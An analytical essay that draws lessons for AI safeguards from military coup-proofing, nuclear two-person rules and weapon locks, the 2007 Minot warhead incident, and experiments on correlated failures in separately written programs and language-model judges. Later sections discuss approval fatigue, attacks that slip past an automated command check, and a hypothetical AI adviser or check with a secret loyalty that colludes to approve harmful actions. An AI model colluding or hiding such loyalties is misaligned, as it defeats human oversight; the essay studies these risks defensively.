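The Iran-Iraq War lasted from 1980 to 1988, long enough to compare the same army at different times. Talmadge studies eight battles or campaigns and finds that Saddam Hussein began to change his practices slightly in 1982 but made large changes only from 1986, mainly in the Republican Guard.

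| Practice | Iraqi forces early in the war | Republican Guard after 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Party loyalty and family ties counted for more than skill | Initiative in battle earned promotion, and incompetent relatives of Saddam lost their posts |
| Training | The party militia got about two months, mostly with small arms | Units rehearsed attacks on full-size models of Iranian positions |
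| Command | Commanders waited for approval from Baghdad | Field commanders had much more control over battles |
| Information | Officers hid failures and were afraid to talk to one another | Saddam lifted restrictions on communication between services |

When Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, it had about 2,750 tanks to Iran's 500 in working order. It still needed about four weeks to take the city of Khorramshahr from 3,000 Iranian regulars and a few thousand Revolutionary Guards, who had little more than rifles, grenades and petrol bombs. Iraqi tanks could not enter the city safely without infantry, and the infantry had never trained for street fighting, so Iraq had to rush two brigades through an improvised course during the battle.

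Officers who reported a failure risked execution, so many hid their losses and got no reinforcements because nobody in Baghdad knew they needed any. Senior officers later said they often learned what was happening at the front from the news media before they heard it from their own commanders.

In meetings in 1986 and 1987, Saddam's generals persuaded him that the guard could not carry out its new attacking role under the old controls. Iran had captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, and in April 1988 about 100,000 Iraqi soldiers retook it within 35 hours. Guard units that had landed on the southern coast met regular troops advancing from the north, as planned, while aircraft and artillery responded to the ground forces' needs. Iraq won four more quick offensives by July, and Iran accepted a ceasefire.

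Iraq had other advantages at Faw. Its troops outnumbered the Iranians by at least six to one and used nerve gas. Iran was running out of volunteers after years of heavy casualties in infantry attacks. Kenneth Pollack, who has studied Arab armies, thinks the Iraqis were mostly following detailed scripts and had improved only modestly.

Talmadge replies that Iraq had better weapons than Iran throughout the war and had used gas since 1983, yet had never won like this before. That is a fair point, but Iran had never been as weak as in 1988. Better evidence comes from the timing and from differences within the Iraqi army. In early 1987, when the changes had just begun, guard units near Basra held their positions but still could not coordinate an attack. At Faw, two regular divisions that had received extra training also fought well. Relaxing the controls probably helped Iraq considerably, but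 we can't tell from these battles how much of the victory it explains.

Iran fits the theory less well. Its leaders promoted officers for their politics and religion, restricted training and split command between the regular army and the Revolutionary Guards. Talmadge expected such troops to break easily, but for most of the war they were extraordinarily willing to fight and die, though they lacked skill. Regular units that had trained with Americans under the Shah fought more competently at first, but Iran's leaders credited those units' victories to the revolutionary forces. Such controls may therefore damage skill and coordination more reliably than the will to fight.

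Saddam still did not fully trust his officers when he gave the guard more freedom. He tightened his hold on the civilian government at the same time, and after the war he removed many of the commanders who had won it. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, attributes the change to how he perceived the threats he faced. The war itself may also have made him safer at home. Talmadge and Piplani (2016), in *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, find that the risk of a coup falls during long wars between states, as McMahon and Slantchev's model predicts. So a ruler may be able to suspend some coup-proofing during a long war, but Saddam took six years to do it.

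### Statistics on wars between and within states

Case studies of four armies can't show how common these problems are. Pilster and Böhmelt argue in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (2011) that coup-proofing harms soldiers' leadership, initiative and ability to coordinate different units. They conclude that an army fights worse the more coup-proofed it is relative to its enemy.

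The comparison with the enemy matters because two armies with the same weakness may fight each other badly, which could explain the stalemate between Iran and Iraq from 1982 to 1986. A country therefore can't judge how much its safeguards will disadvantage it in war without knowing what its opponents do. If a rival drops similar safeguards, the disadvantage grows even though nothing has changed at home.

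Coup-proofing could also make rebellion more likely. In *Trading coups for civil war* (2014), Powell argues that African leaders strengthened the forces that protect them from coups and neglected the regular armies that have to fight rebels. The protective forces may be strong enough to defeat a rebellion, but a ruler who fears a coup will hesitate to send them away from the capital.

Powell (2017) tests this idea in *Leader survival strategies*, using data on authoritarian regimes around the world from 1971 to 2011. Heavily coup-proofed regimes were considerably more likely to face a civil war when the risk of a coup was high, but coup-proofing made no difference when the risk was low. This suggests that much of the harm comes from keeping good troops at home rather than from having separate forces.

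The result may depend on fairly few cases. If Sudduth is right that rulers do less coup-proofing as the risk of a coup rises, few regimes should combine heavy coup-proofing with high risk. Causation could also run the other way, since early signs of a rebellion might encourage officers to plan a coup.

The harm coup-proofing does to military performance may also vary within a country. *Capital gains* (2026) examines how counterbalancing changes the tendency of government troops to fight less well farther from the capital. Studies that give each country a single score for military effectiveness would miss such differences.

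### Why rulers accept a weaker army

Talmadge argues that rulers prioritize guarding against coups because a coup can remove them in hours, while rebellions, protests and most foreign wars leave them some time to respond.

Suppose coup-proofing lowers a ruler's yearly risk of falling to a coup from 3 to 2 percent but raises his chance of losing a war from 40 to 60 percent, and half of all defeats remove him from office. If his country fights a war every 25 years on average, the extra defeats add 0.4 percentage points to his yearly risk of losing office, which is less than the 1-point drop in coup risk. If it fights every five years, they add 2 points, and coup-proofing leaves him less safe. In both cases, the population suffers from the extra defeats, including those the ruler survives.

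Democracies have also accepted weaker armies to protect themselves from their own soldiers. *Coups and Conflict* (Powell 2012) describes how the United States cut its army to 700 men within six months of the end of the Revolutionary War, then to a guard of 80 privates and some officers at two forts. Many of the country's founders considered a standing army a danger to liberty, even though Spain held territory on its borders and the war with Britain had only just ended.

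Rulers can also try to compensate for a weak army. Brown, Fariss and McMahon argue in *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* that such rulers pursue chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and form alliances when they face foreign threats. Iraq's use of gas fits this argument. The link with alliances is harder to interpret, because a ruler who already has a powerful protector can weaken the army at less risk. Another response is to avoid fights, and Powell finds that coup-proofing makes leaders less likely to start disputes with other states.

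These substitutes can create new dangers. A ruler who replaces reliable battalions with nerve gas may reduce his risk of a coup, but he doesn't make neighboring countries any safer, and he still needs people to guard the gas.

### The separate costs

The drawbacks of coup-proofing have different causes, so a safeguard for AI systems could have some of them without the others. For example, using a second AI supplier costs money but doesn't have to slow the work down if the two systems run at the same time.

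- **Delay.** Orders take longer when more people have to approve them. An average can hide how serious this is, because approvals are likely to pile up in an emergency, when many units need decisions at once. A rule that requires human approval for an AI agent's actions should therefore be tested under heavy load.
- **Poor information.** Barriers that stop plotters from communicating also stop honest units from warning one another. AI agents that can't exchange messages might each see a small part of a cyberattack without any of them recognizing it. Punishing bad news causes a different problem, which better communication channels won't solve.
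- **Duplicated spending.** Powell (2014), in *Regime vulnerability and the diversionary threat of force*, notes that counterbalancing takes resources away from the regular forces. In 1980 Iraq's party militia had 250,000 members, more than its army, navy and air force combined, but little ability to fight a war. With AI, the equivalent would be paying for a second system that is too weak to check the first.
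- **Lost initiative.** Officers who need permission for everything stop looking for opportunities, and faster approvals may not change this habit. AI agents don't need to fear execution to behave similarly, since training that penalizes every unauthorized step could also teach them to do nothing when quick action would help.
- **Lost skill.** Rulers who distrust talented officers promote worse ones and limit their practice. An institution might likewise choose a weaker AI model because it is easier to control. This may be a sensible trade, but the institution should compare how well the two models do the actual job, including during an attack by someone using the stronger one.
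- **Poor coordination.** Separate forces can each be good at their work and still fail together, as Syria's did in 1973. Tests of individual AI systems won't reveal this cost, so institutions would have to run exercises in which the systems and their human operators work together at short notice.

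## Operating records of two-person rules and nuclear weapon locks

Preventing the misuse of nuclear weapons is a small version of the problem that coup-proofing tries to solve. Any of the people who have to work close to a weapon might misuse it, yet it must be ready within minutes if the president orders its use. The United States makes these people work in pairs and fits many of the weapons with locks that need a code sent from elsewhere. Both measures have operated for decades, so their records show what they prevent and how they weaken in ordinary use.

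### People who must act together

The two-person rule requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, according to the Department of Defense's handbook chapter *Nuclear Surety*. Both must have passed a reliability screening, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorized. A guard who lacked that knowledge could watch a technician sabotage a weapon without realizing it.

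Under the Department of Defense instruction *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), which took effect in December 2024, no one cleared to know how a weapon's protections could fail against a deliberate attack may join a two-person team that could reach a weapon.

Launching missiles takes more people. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles (Knight-Boyle 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). Each crew checks the codes in the order against a sealed card from a safe. The two officers then turn their keys together to cast one vote, and votes from two of the five crews launch the missiles.

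No crew can launch alone, but reluctant crews would also struggle to stop a launch. If all six officers in three crews refused, the launch would still go ahead. Four officers could stop it only if each was in a different crew. If each crew independently had a 50 percent chance of refusing, the launch would still go ahead 81 percent of the time.

### Locks that began as a way to control allies

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code, which the government can keep far from the weapon. President Kennedy ordered the installation of these locks in June 1962, in a memorandum titled "Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO", which Interhack's *National Security Action Memorandum 160* reproduces.

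The main worry behind the locks was American weapons in allied hands. *Permissive Action Links*, a web page by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, quotes an account of an American inspection in Germany and Turkey. The inspectors found an allied plane on the runway with working nuclear weapons on board and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked what he would do if the pilot tried to take off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and one of them told him to shoot the bomb instead.

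*Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) reports that the American military strongly opposed the locks. Officers resented the idea that anyone might distrust them, and feared that a lock would fail when they needed the weapon. They later accepted the locks because they could deploy locked weapons closer to the front line without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Installation was still slow. Some weapons in Greece or Turkey had no locks in 1974, and in 1981 about half of the locks in Europe were still mechanical combination locks.

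Missiles based in the United States had a different device, which controlled the launch rather than the warhead. Bellovin (2004) stresses this distinction in *The secret code is 00000000* because a thief who removed the warhead would leave the launch control behind. *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025) says the government added launch codes to guard against the crews, who had found ways for one person to turn both keys. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who took the matter to Congress, said the launch code was eight zeros for years, but the Air Force denied in 2014 that it had ever used such a code.

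If Blair is right, this is a clear case of what the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the "paradox of control". His US Senate testimony, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Feaver 2017), explains that strict controls give subordinates a reason to find workarounds, especially if the controls might stop them from doing their jobs. Superiors who don't know about the workarounds may believe the controls are stronger than they are.

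### Always and never

The generals had good reason to fear locks. A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders it and never detonate otherwise, and measures that help with one aim often hinder the other. A code can get lost, or an attack can kill the people who hold it. Feaver points out that if an enemy thought a first strike could make the American arsenal unusable, it would have a strong incentive to strike early in a crisis.

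In the 1950s President Eisenhower dealt with this danger by authorizing some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left them unable to reach him in time. Knight-Boyle also describes standing orders for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. In 1961 McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy that a subordinate commander who couldn't reach him might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. President Johnson cut back the standing orders in 1968, and the last formal grant of advance authority seems to have ended in 1992. Better warning and communications made these changes possible, because presidents no longer had to delegate authority in advance to be sure of a quick response.

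The two aims also differ in how easily anyone can test them. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), the military runs trials to estimate the chance that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out. But the Department of Defense requires that the chance of a premature detonation in normal conditions be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. That rate is too low to observe, so engineers have to calculate it from the reliability of the parts.

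For accidents such as plane crashes, the limit on the chance of a nuclear detonation is one in a million. Bellovin's web page quotes the physicist Sidney Drell on how a weapon meets this limit. It has two separate safety switches, each with less than a one in a thousand chance of failing, and engineers multiply the two figures. This calculation is valid only if the switches fail independently. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, because a person who wants to set off a weapon may try to defeat both switches.

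### How many approvals to require

Multi-party authorization generalizes the two-person rule by requiring *k* out of *n* approvers to consent. Raising *k* makes misuse harder but legitimate use less reliable. Raising *n* does the reverse, because each added approver can replace an absent one but might also be corrupt.

Suppose each approver has a 5 percent chance of being corrupt and a 5 percent chance of being unreachable, independently of the others. Under a 2-of-3 rule, misuse requires at least two corrupt approvers. The probability of that is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 percent. The probability that a valid request fails because at least two approvers are unreachable is the same.

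| Approvals required | Chance that enough approvers are corrupt | Chance that absences block a valid request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |

A 2-of-3 rule is better than a single approver for both "always" and "never", so the two goals conflict less strictly than it first seems. The 2-of-5 rule, which missile crews use, clearly favors "always". These figures would be much worse if the approvers tended to fail together.

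An institution can enforce a two-person rule through procedure, which people may ignore, or build it into the lock. Some nuclear locks require two different codes entered at nearly the same time, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. Bellovin describes an older version, a four-digit combination lock for which two people each held half the combination. This was weaker than it sounds, because each person had only 100 combinations left to try instead of 10,000.

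The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method in 1979 that avoids this weakness. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the scheme chooses a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but countless lines pass through a single point. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number, so that one point reveals nothing about the secret. If *k* people must agree, the scheme uses a curve that takes *k* points to determine.

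Secret sharing protects a key only until people use it. Once two people combine their shares, the whole key exists on some computer, and whoever controls that computer can copy it and act alone next time. Changing the key after each use would help, and the operators of nuclear locks also change their codes regularly. But changing the key doesn't protect a file that someone has already copied, because the old key still opens the copy.

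### Why the locks do not restrain a president

All of these barriers apply to people below the president. The crews are bound by a two-person rule, but the president is the sole authority for using American nuclear weapons, as the 2024 instruction states, and needs nobody's consent. The president carries a card with a code that proves the president's identity to a command center, not the codes that unlock the weapons. The command center sends out the unlocking codes with the order.

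Senior officers can advise the president, but if the president decides to go ahead, they must pass on the order and carry it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). They must also refuse an illegal order. Robert Kehler, a former head of the command responsible for nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called without any apparent crisis, he would first ask what was going on. Such questioning would probably slow down an irrational president. It would help less if the president first created a crisis that made the order look lawful, or if an attack seemed to be under way, when a president may have less than ten minutes to decide.

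This restraint depends on having people to carry out the order. Feaver says it has been technically possible for decades to build a launch system that involves no people after the president's decision, but that every generation of leaders has considered it foolhardy.

American leaders gave the authority to order a nuclear strike to one elected person, the president, partly because they feared their generals. One general who served under Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, later said he had worried that Power was unstable and could launch the force by himself. The arrangement protects whoever is already in charge, as other coup-proofing does.

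The Soviet Union relied more on rival institutions. In 1971 it turned down an American offer of lock technology and, according to Bellovin, preferred "people watching people who watched still other people". The military, the KGB and a political officer were all involved in controlling its weapons, much as in the older system of commissars. Such a system fails if the watchers join one another's plots, as the head of the KGB did in 1991.

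### Four missed checks at Minot

On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana without anyone on board knowing. The crews thought they were moving twelve cruise missiles without warheads, on two racks of six. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the mistake to a late change of plan. Staff at Minot had decided to replace one of the racks with another, but they did not update the crews' daily work documents. The crews collected the original rack, which still had its warheads.

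Four groups should have noticed:

- The crew that opened the storage building should have checked every missile before anyone did anything else. This takes about 45 minutes, and they did not do it properly.
- The crew that towed the missiles to the plane should have checked them again, but connected the trailer while the initial check was still going on.
- The crew chief at the aircraft accepted the load without verifying it.
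- The aircrew had to inspect both racks. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, an officer looked at only one, which happened to be the rack without warheads.

The missiles then sat at Barksdale for nine hours before a crew there followed the procedure and found the warheads.

All four groups believed that the missiles were harmless, and each could assume that somebody earlier had checked, so a fifth check of the same kind might have made little difference. If the groups had instead made independent errors, each missing a loaded rack 10 percent of the time, all four would have missed it one time in 10,000.

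The safeguards had been weakening for years. Minot had once used orange cones and placards on several sides to mark racks without warheads, but by 2007 it used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring bomber crews to compare serial numbers and sign a form whenever weapons changed hands, though it kept this rule for missile warheads that left the base. Some of the other crews the inquiry interviewed did not think an instruction to "verify" the payload meant physically looking at it. Inspectors had missed all of this, partly because their exercises sometimes involved preparing only one aircraft.

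The US Air Force's *Blue Ribbon Review Report on the 2007 Minot Incident* (2008) reaches a milder conclusion, that the service's nuclear safeguards were "sound" but needed strengthening. Nobody tried to use the warheads, and one incident can't show how often such checks fail. Still, the crews' confusion about the rules suggests that the problem at Minot went beyond one morning's mistakes. The Defense Science Board wanted the signed forms back and told the Air Force to stop storing nuclear weapons alongside missiles without warheads. Both changes would help because they don't depend on people suspecting a load they expect to be safe.

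### Two people for access to model weights

AI developers face a similar problem with model weights, the numbers that training produces and a computer uses to run the model. Anyone with a full copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic announced that one of its more than 100 security controls requires two people to authorize access to model weights. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

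The two-person rule suits the copying of model weights fairly well. Few people have a good reason to copy weights, and an improper copy can do lasting harm, so a company can reasonably examine each request carefully. A limit on how fast data can leave adds protection that does not depend on anyone's attention. If a model's weights filled one terabyte and data could leave at no more than 10 megabits per second, a thief would need about nine days to copy them.

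Bellovin advises controlling access by finding the one path that everyone must take and blocking it. That is easier with a bomb, which has to receive an electrical signal before it can detonate, than with model weights. A company that serves millions of customers keeps working copies of its weights on many computers, and the administrators of those computers might reach them without making a request. Controls on copying also don't restrict what people do with a model that is already running. An executive who can appoint and dismiss both approvers is in much the same position as a president with sole authority.

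The approvers may rely on AI. Suppose two officials each wrongly approve 5 percent of harmful requests. If they judge independently, both will approve only 0.25 percent of them. If both follow one AI adviser that wrongly recommends approving 5 percent of harmful requests, both will approve 5 percent, so the second signature adds no protection. The four crews at Minot had a similar problem because they shared one false belief about the load.

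An adviser with a secret loyalty would be worse than these averages suggest. It could give excellent advice for years and give bad advice only on the one request that its hidden principal needed approved. Institutions could reduce this danger by having one official read the original request before seeing any AI advice. Giving each official an adviser from a different model lineage might also help, but only if the models don't make the same mistakes.

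### When requests come faster than people can judge them

AI agents ask for permission far more often than people ask to move nuclear warheads. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention.

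Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did programming tasks and one request in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

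An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Requiring a person's approval as well would have added very little here, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check let through.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to favor this result, since it wanted to replace the requests with the automated check. The testers were also working on somebody else's project in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. But these factors do not explain the decline within sessions as easily, and that decline is consistent with what happened at Minot, where routine work had also weakened the checks.

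Feaver's paradox of control also appears in Anthropic's figures. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests switched off. An institution that counted only the requests its staff approved would miss all of this activity.

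Hiring more approvers soon becomes impractical. If a group of agents makes 300 requests an hour and each takes two minutes to judge, one approval per request would keep 10 people busy full time, and a two-person rule would need 20. Asking people to approve fewer, more important decisions seems more promising. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. They appear to read the plans, though they may reject many of them for reasons unrelated to safety.

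Automated checks can handle the remaining requests without getting tired, but they can still be fooled. When the AI safety organization Apollo Research wrote attacks to get past Anthropic's check, the check missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after improvements. Those attacks tested whether the check could recognize harmful actions. Collusion between AI systems would pose a different problem if the agent and the check descended from the same model, since a secret loyalty in that model might lead the check to approve the agent's harmful actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

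## Experiments on whether separately built programs and AI models fail together

Long before anyone relied on AI advisers, software engineers worried that separate safeguards would make the same mistakes. Two copies of one program fail on the same inputs, so engineers hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail on different ones. Researchers have since tested this with programs written by people and by AI agents, and with language models. In most of these experiments, separately built systems failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, although using several of them often still helped.

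### What one shared cause does to three safeguards

Suppose an institution has three safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. If they fail independently, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more likely, all three fail together 0.1 percent of the time (0.1³).

Now suppose that 30 percent of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that affects all three at once, such as a faulty update to software they share. This cause occurs 3 percent of the time, and each safeguard also fails for its own reasons 7 percent of the time. The chance that all three fail is then about 0.03 + 0.07³, or 3 percent, which is thirty times higher than if they failed independently.

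Engineers call this common-mode failure, meaning that one cause defeats several supposedly separate safeguards. Adding two more safeguards of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared cause would still defeat all five 3 percent of the time. Improving each safeguard without addressing the shared cause wouldn't help much either. The institution has to make that cause less common. If it struck only 1 percent of the time, all three safeguards would fail together about 1 percent of the time.

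### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program for the same task, and the versions run side by side and vote on each result. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its wing flaps. Swedish railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the programs' outputs differed. If each version fails once in a thousand cases and the failures are independent, three versions will fail together once in a billion cases. Some supporters concluded that each version would need less testing.

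Knight and Leveson (1986) suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on hard problems even when they work alone. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, they asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could use any reference books but could not discuss the project with one another.

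Each program then had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because using the same set might have removed the same mistakes from all of them. They then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs for each input with those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 inputs with joint failures, according to a calculation in *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software blog Shape of Code. The difference is too large to be luck. Bad habits learned at one university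 don't explain it either, because programs from the two universities also failed together.

### Why hard inputs defeat many authors at once

Programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each program has a 10 percent chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on 0.1 percent of all inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the inputs, or one in 10,000.

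David Eckhardt and L. D. Lee published the general theory of joint failures in 1985. If *θ* is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, two such programs fail together at a rate equal to the square of the average *θ* plus the variance of *θ* across inputs. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so on any real task the programs will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

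One mistake in the experiment concerned three points on a straight line. A program can detect this by checking whether the angle the points form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of the two angles. As a result, one program failed 231 of the 1,000,000 tests and another failed 37, and the first failed every test that the second did. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been 231 × 37 / 1,000,000, or less than 0.01.

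Programs that share a mistake do not always fail together, though. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times for this reason, but two or more of them failed on the same input only eight times.

Programs can also fail together because of different mistakes. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that many joint failures came from mistakes that looked unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the programs. The same kind of input exposed them. Someone who only compared the programs' code would have missed this, so the safest way to find out whether two systems fail together is to run them on the same difficult cases.

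### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA who championed N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise, with a small task, a specification of only six pages, and 200 tests, which were too few for software that lives might depend on. They also said that their own experiment, with six programs in six languages, had different results. Of the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs, only one pair was identical.

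Knight and Leveson reply that the UCLA group counted identical faults and never tested whether the failures were independent. Their own programs failed on an average of 0.07 percent of inputs, a lower rate than in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also point to a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which used methods close to those the critics recommended and involved one of the critics, John Kelly. That study also found that failures were not independent. This is probably the best answer to the criticism, because it shows that a more careful process did not remove the problem.

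The critics' objection to the size of the task was stronger. The programs averaged about 550 lines, and Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for this problem. All the university experiments also relied on students. But experience may not have helped much, since the failures of one participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience correlated with those of a student who had none.

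N-version programming still made failures much rarer in the experiment. Groups of three programs that voted failed on about 40 inputs per million, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups would have been roughly 3 × 0.0007², or 1.5 per million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the actual rate by a factor of nearly thirty.

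Such an error matters most where safety rules demand extreme reliability. American aviation authorities in practice allow critical aircraft systems to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Testing one system for that long would take more than 100,000 years. A manufacturer could instead test each version separately and multiply the failure probabilities, but only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify that assumption at such low failure rates.

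### AI agents repeat the experiment

AI agents can now write separate versions of a program in minutes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 23 AI models through five programming products. They asked each model for a program in Python, one in Rust and one in Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed 200 tests.

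Twenty-seven of these 48 programs never failed on a million inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently. Using a different company's product did not reliably prevent shared failures. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different products, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs drew the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes a different circle.

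Having the programs vote in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. But one program failed 10,469 times, and without it the average for single programs would have been about 173, so much of the benefit came from outvoting one bad program. That is still useful, since an institution may not know in advance which program is bad. The result is less reassuring for an institution whose programs are all good but share a weakness.

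### Language models that give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. They used two public collections of results, one with answers from 349 models to about 12,000 questions and the other with answers from 71 models to about 14,000. They looked only at questions that both models got wrong, because two good models will agree on most questions by both being right.

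When two models in the smaller group were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger group, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. The more accurate two models were, the more often they agreed when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

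Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably agree on them too. Faulty answer keys could also exaggerate the pattern. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and be counted as making the same mistake, and this will happen most often with the most accurate models. Faulty keys seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 33 and 60 percent, but they might explain part of the trend with accuracy.

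Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who use language models to screen applicants. Each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each employer had independently chosen a quarter of applicants at random, only 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Some of the agreement about whom to reject is reasonable, since some applicants are weaker, but it shows how institutions that choose their models separately can still reach the same decisions.

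*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on a different set of 62 tasks, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. The two studies may have used different versions of the models, but their results suggest that how often two models fail together can vary greatly with the task. An institution should therefore test whether models make the same errors on the specific job it wants them to do.

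### What similarity does to a model that judges another

Shared mistakes are especially harmful when one AI model checks another's work, because a judge that holds the same false belief will approve the error. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a score for how similar two models are:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

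The simplest version of the measure records only whether each answer is right or wrong. If two independent models are each right 90 percent of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of the questions (0.9² + 0.1²). If two models with the same accuracy actually do so on 91 percent, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this version by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to every option.

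They then had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to as many as 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model 67 percent correct. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for each model's accuracy.

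A comparison of 130 models found that models from different developers made more similar mistakes as they became more capable. If this trend continues, AI judges could become less independent just as people come to rely on them more.

A weaker judge can also mistake right answers for wrong ones. Kim and colleagues found that judges marked down models more accurate than themselves for this reason. An institution that checks a strong model with a weak one may therefore block good work as well as approve bad work.

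### Why more judges add little

An institution might try to solve this problem with a panel of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent votes. Here *φ* was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2 votes. An unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 1/0.391, or 2.6 votes.

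The panel was right 72 percent of the time, almost the same rate as its best member. A panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94 percent of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

The correct answer in this test was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so the models may sometimes have had a defensible reading that most people did not share. This would still be a problem for a panel that is supposed to apply human judgment, but it is different from nine models getting a plain fact wrong.

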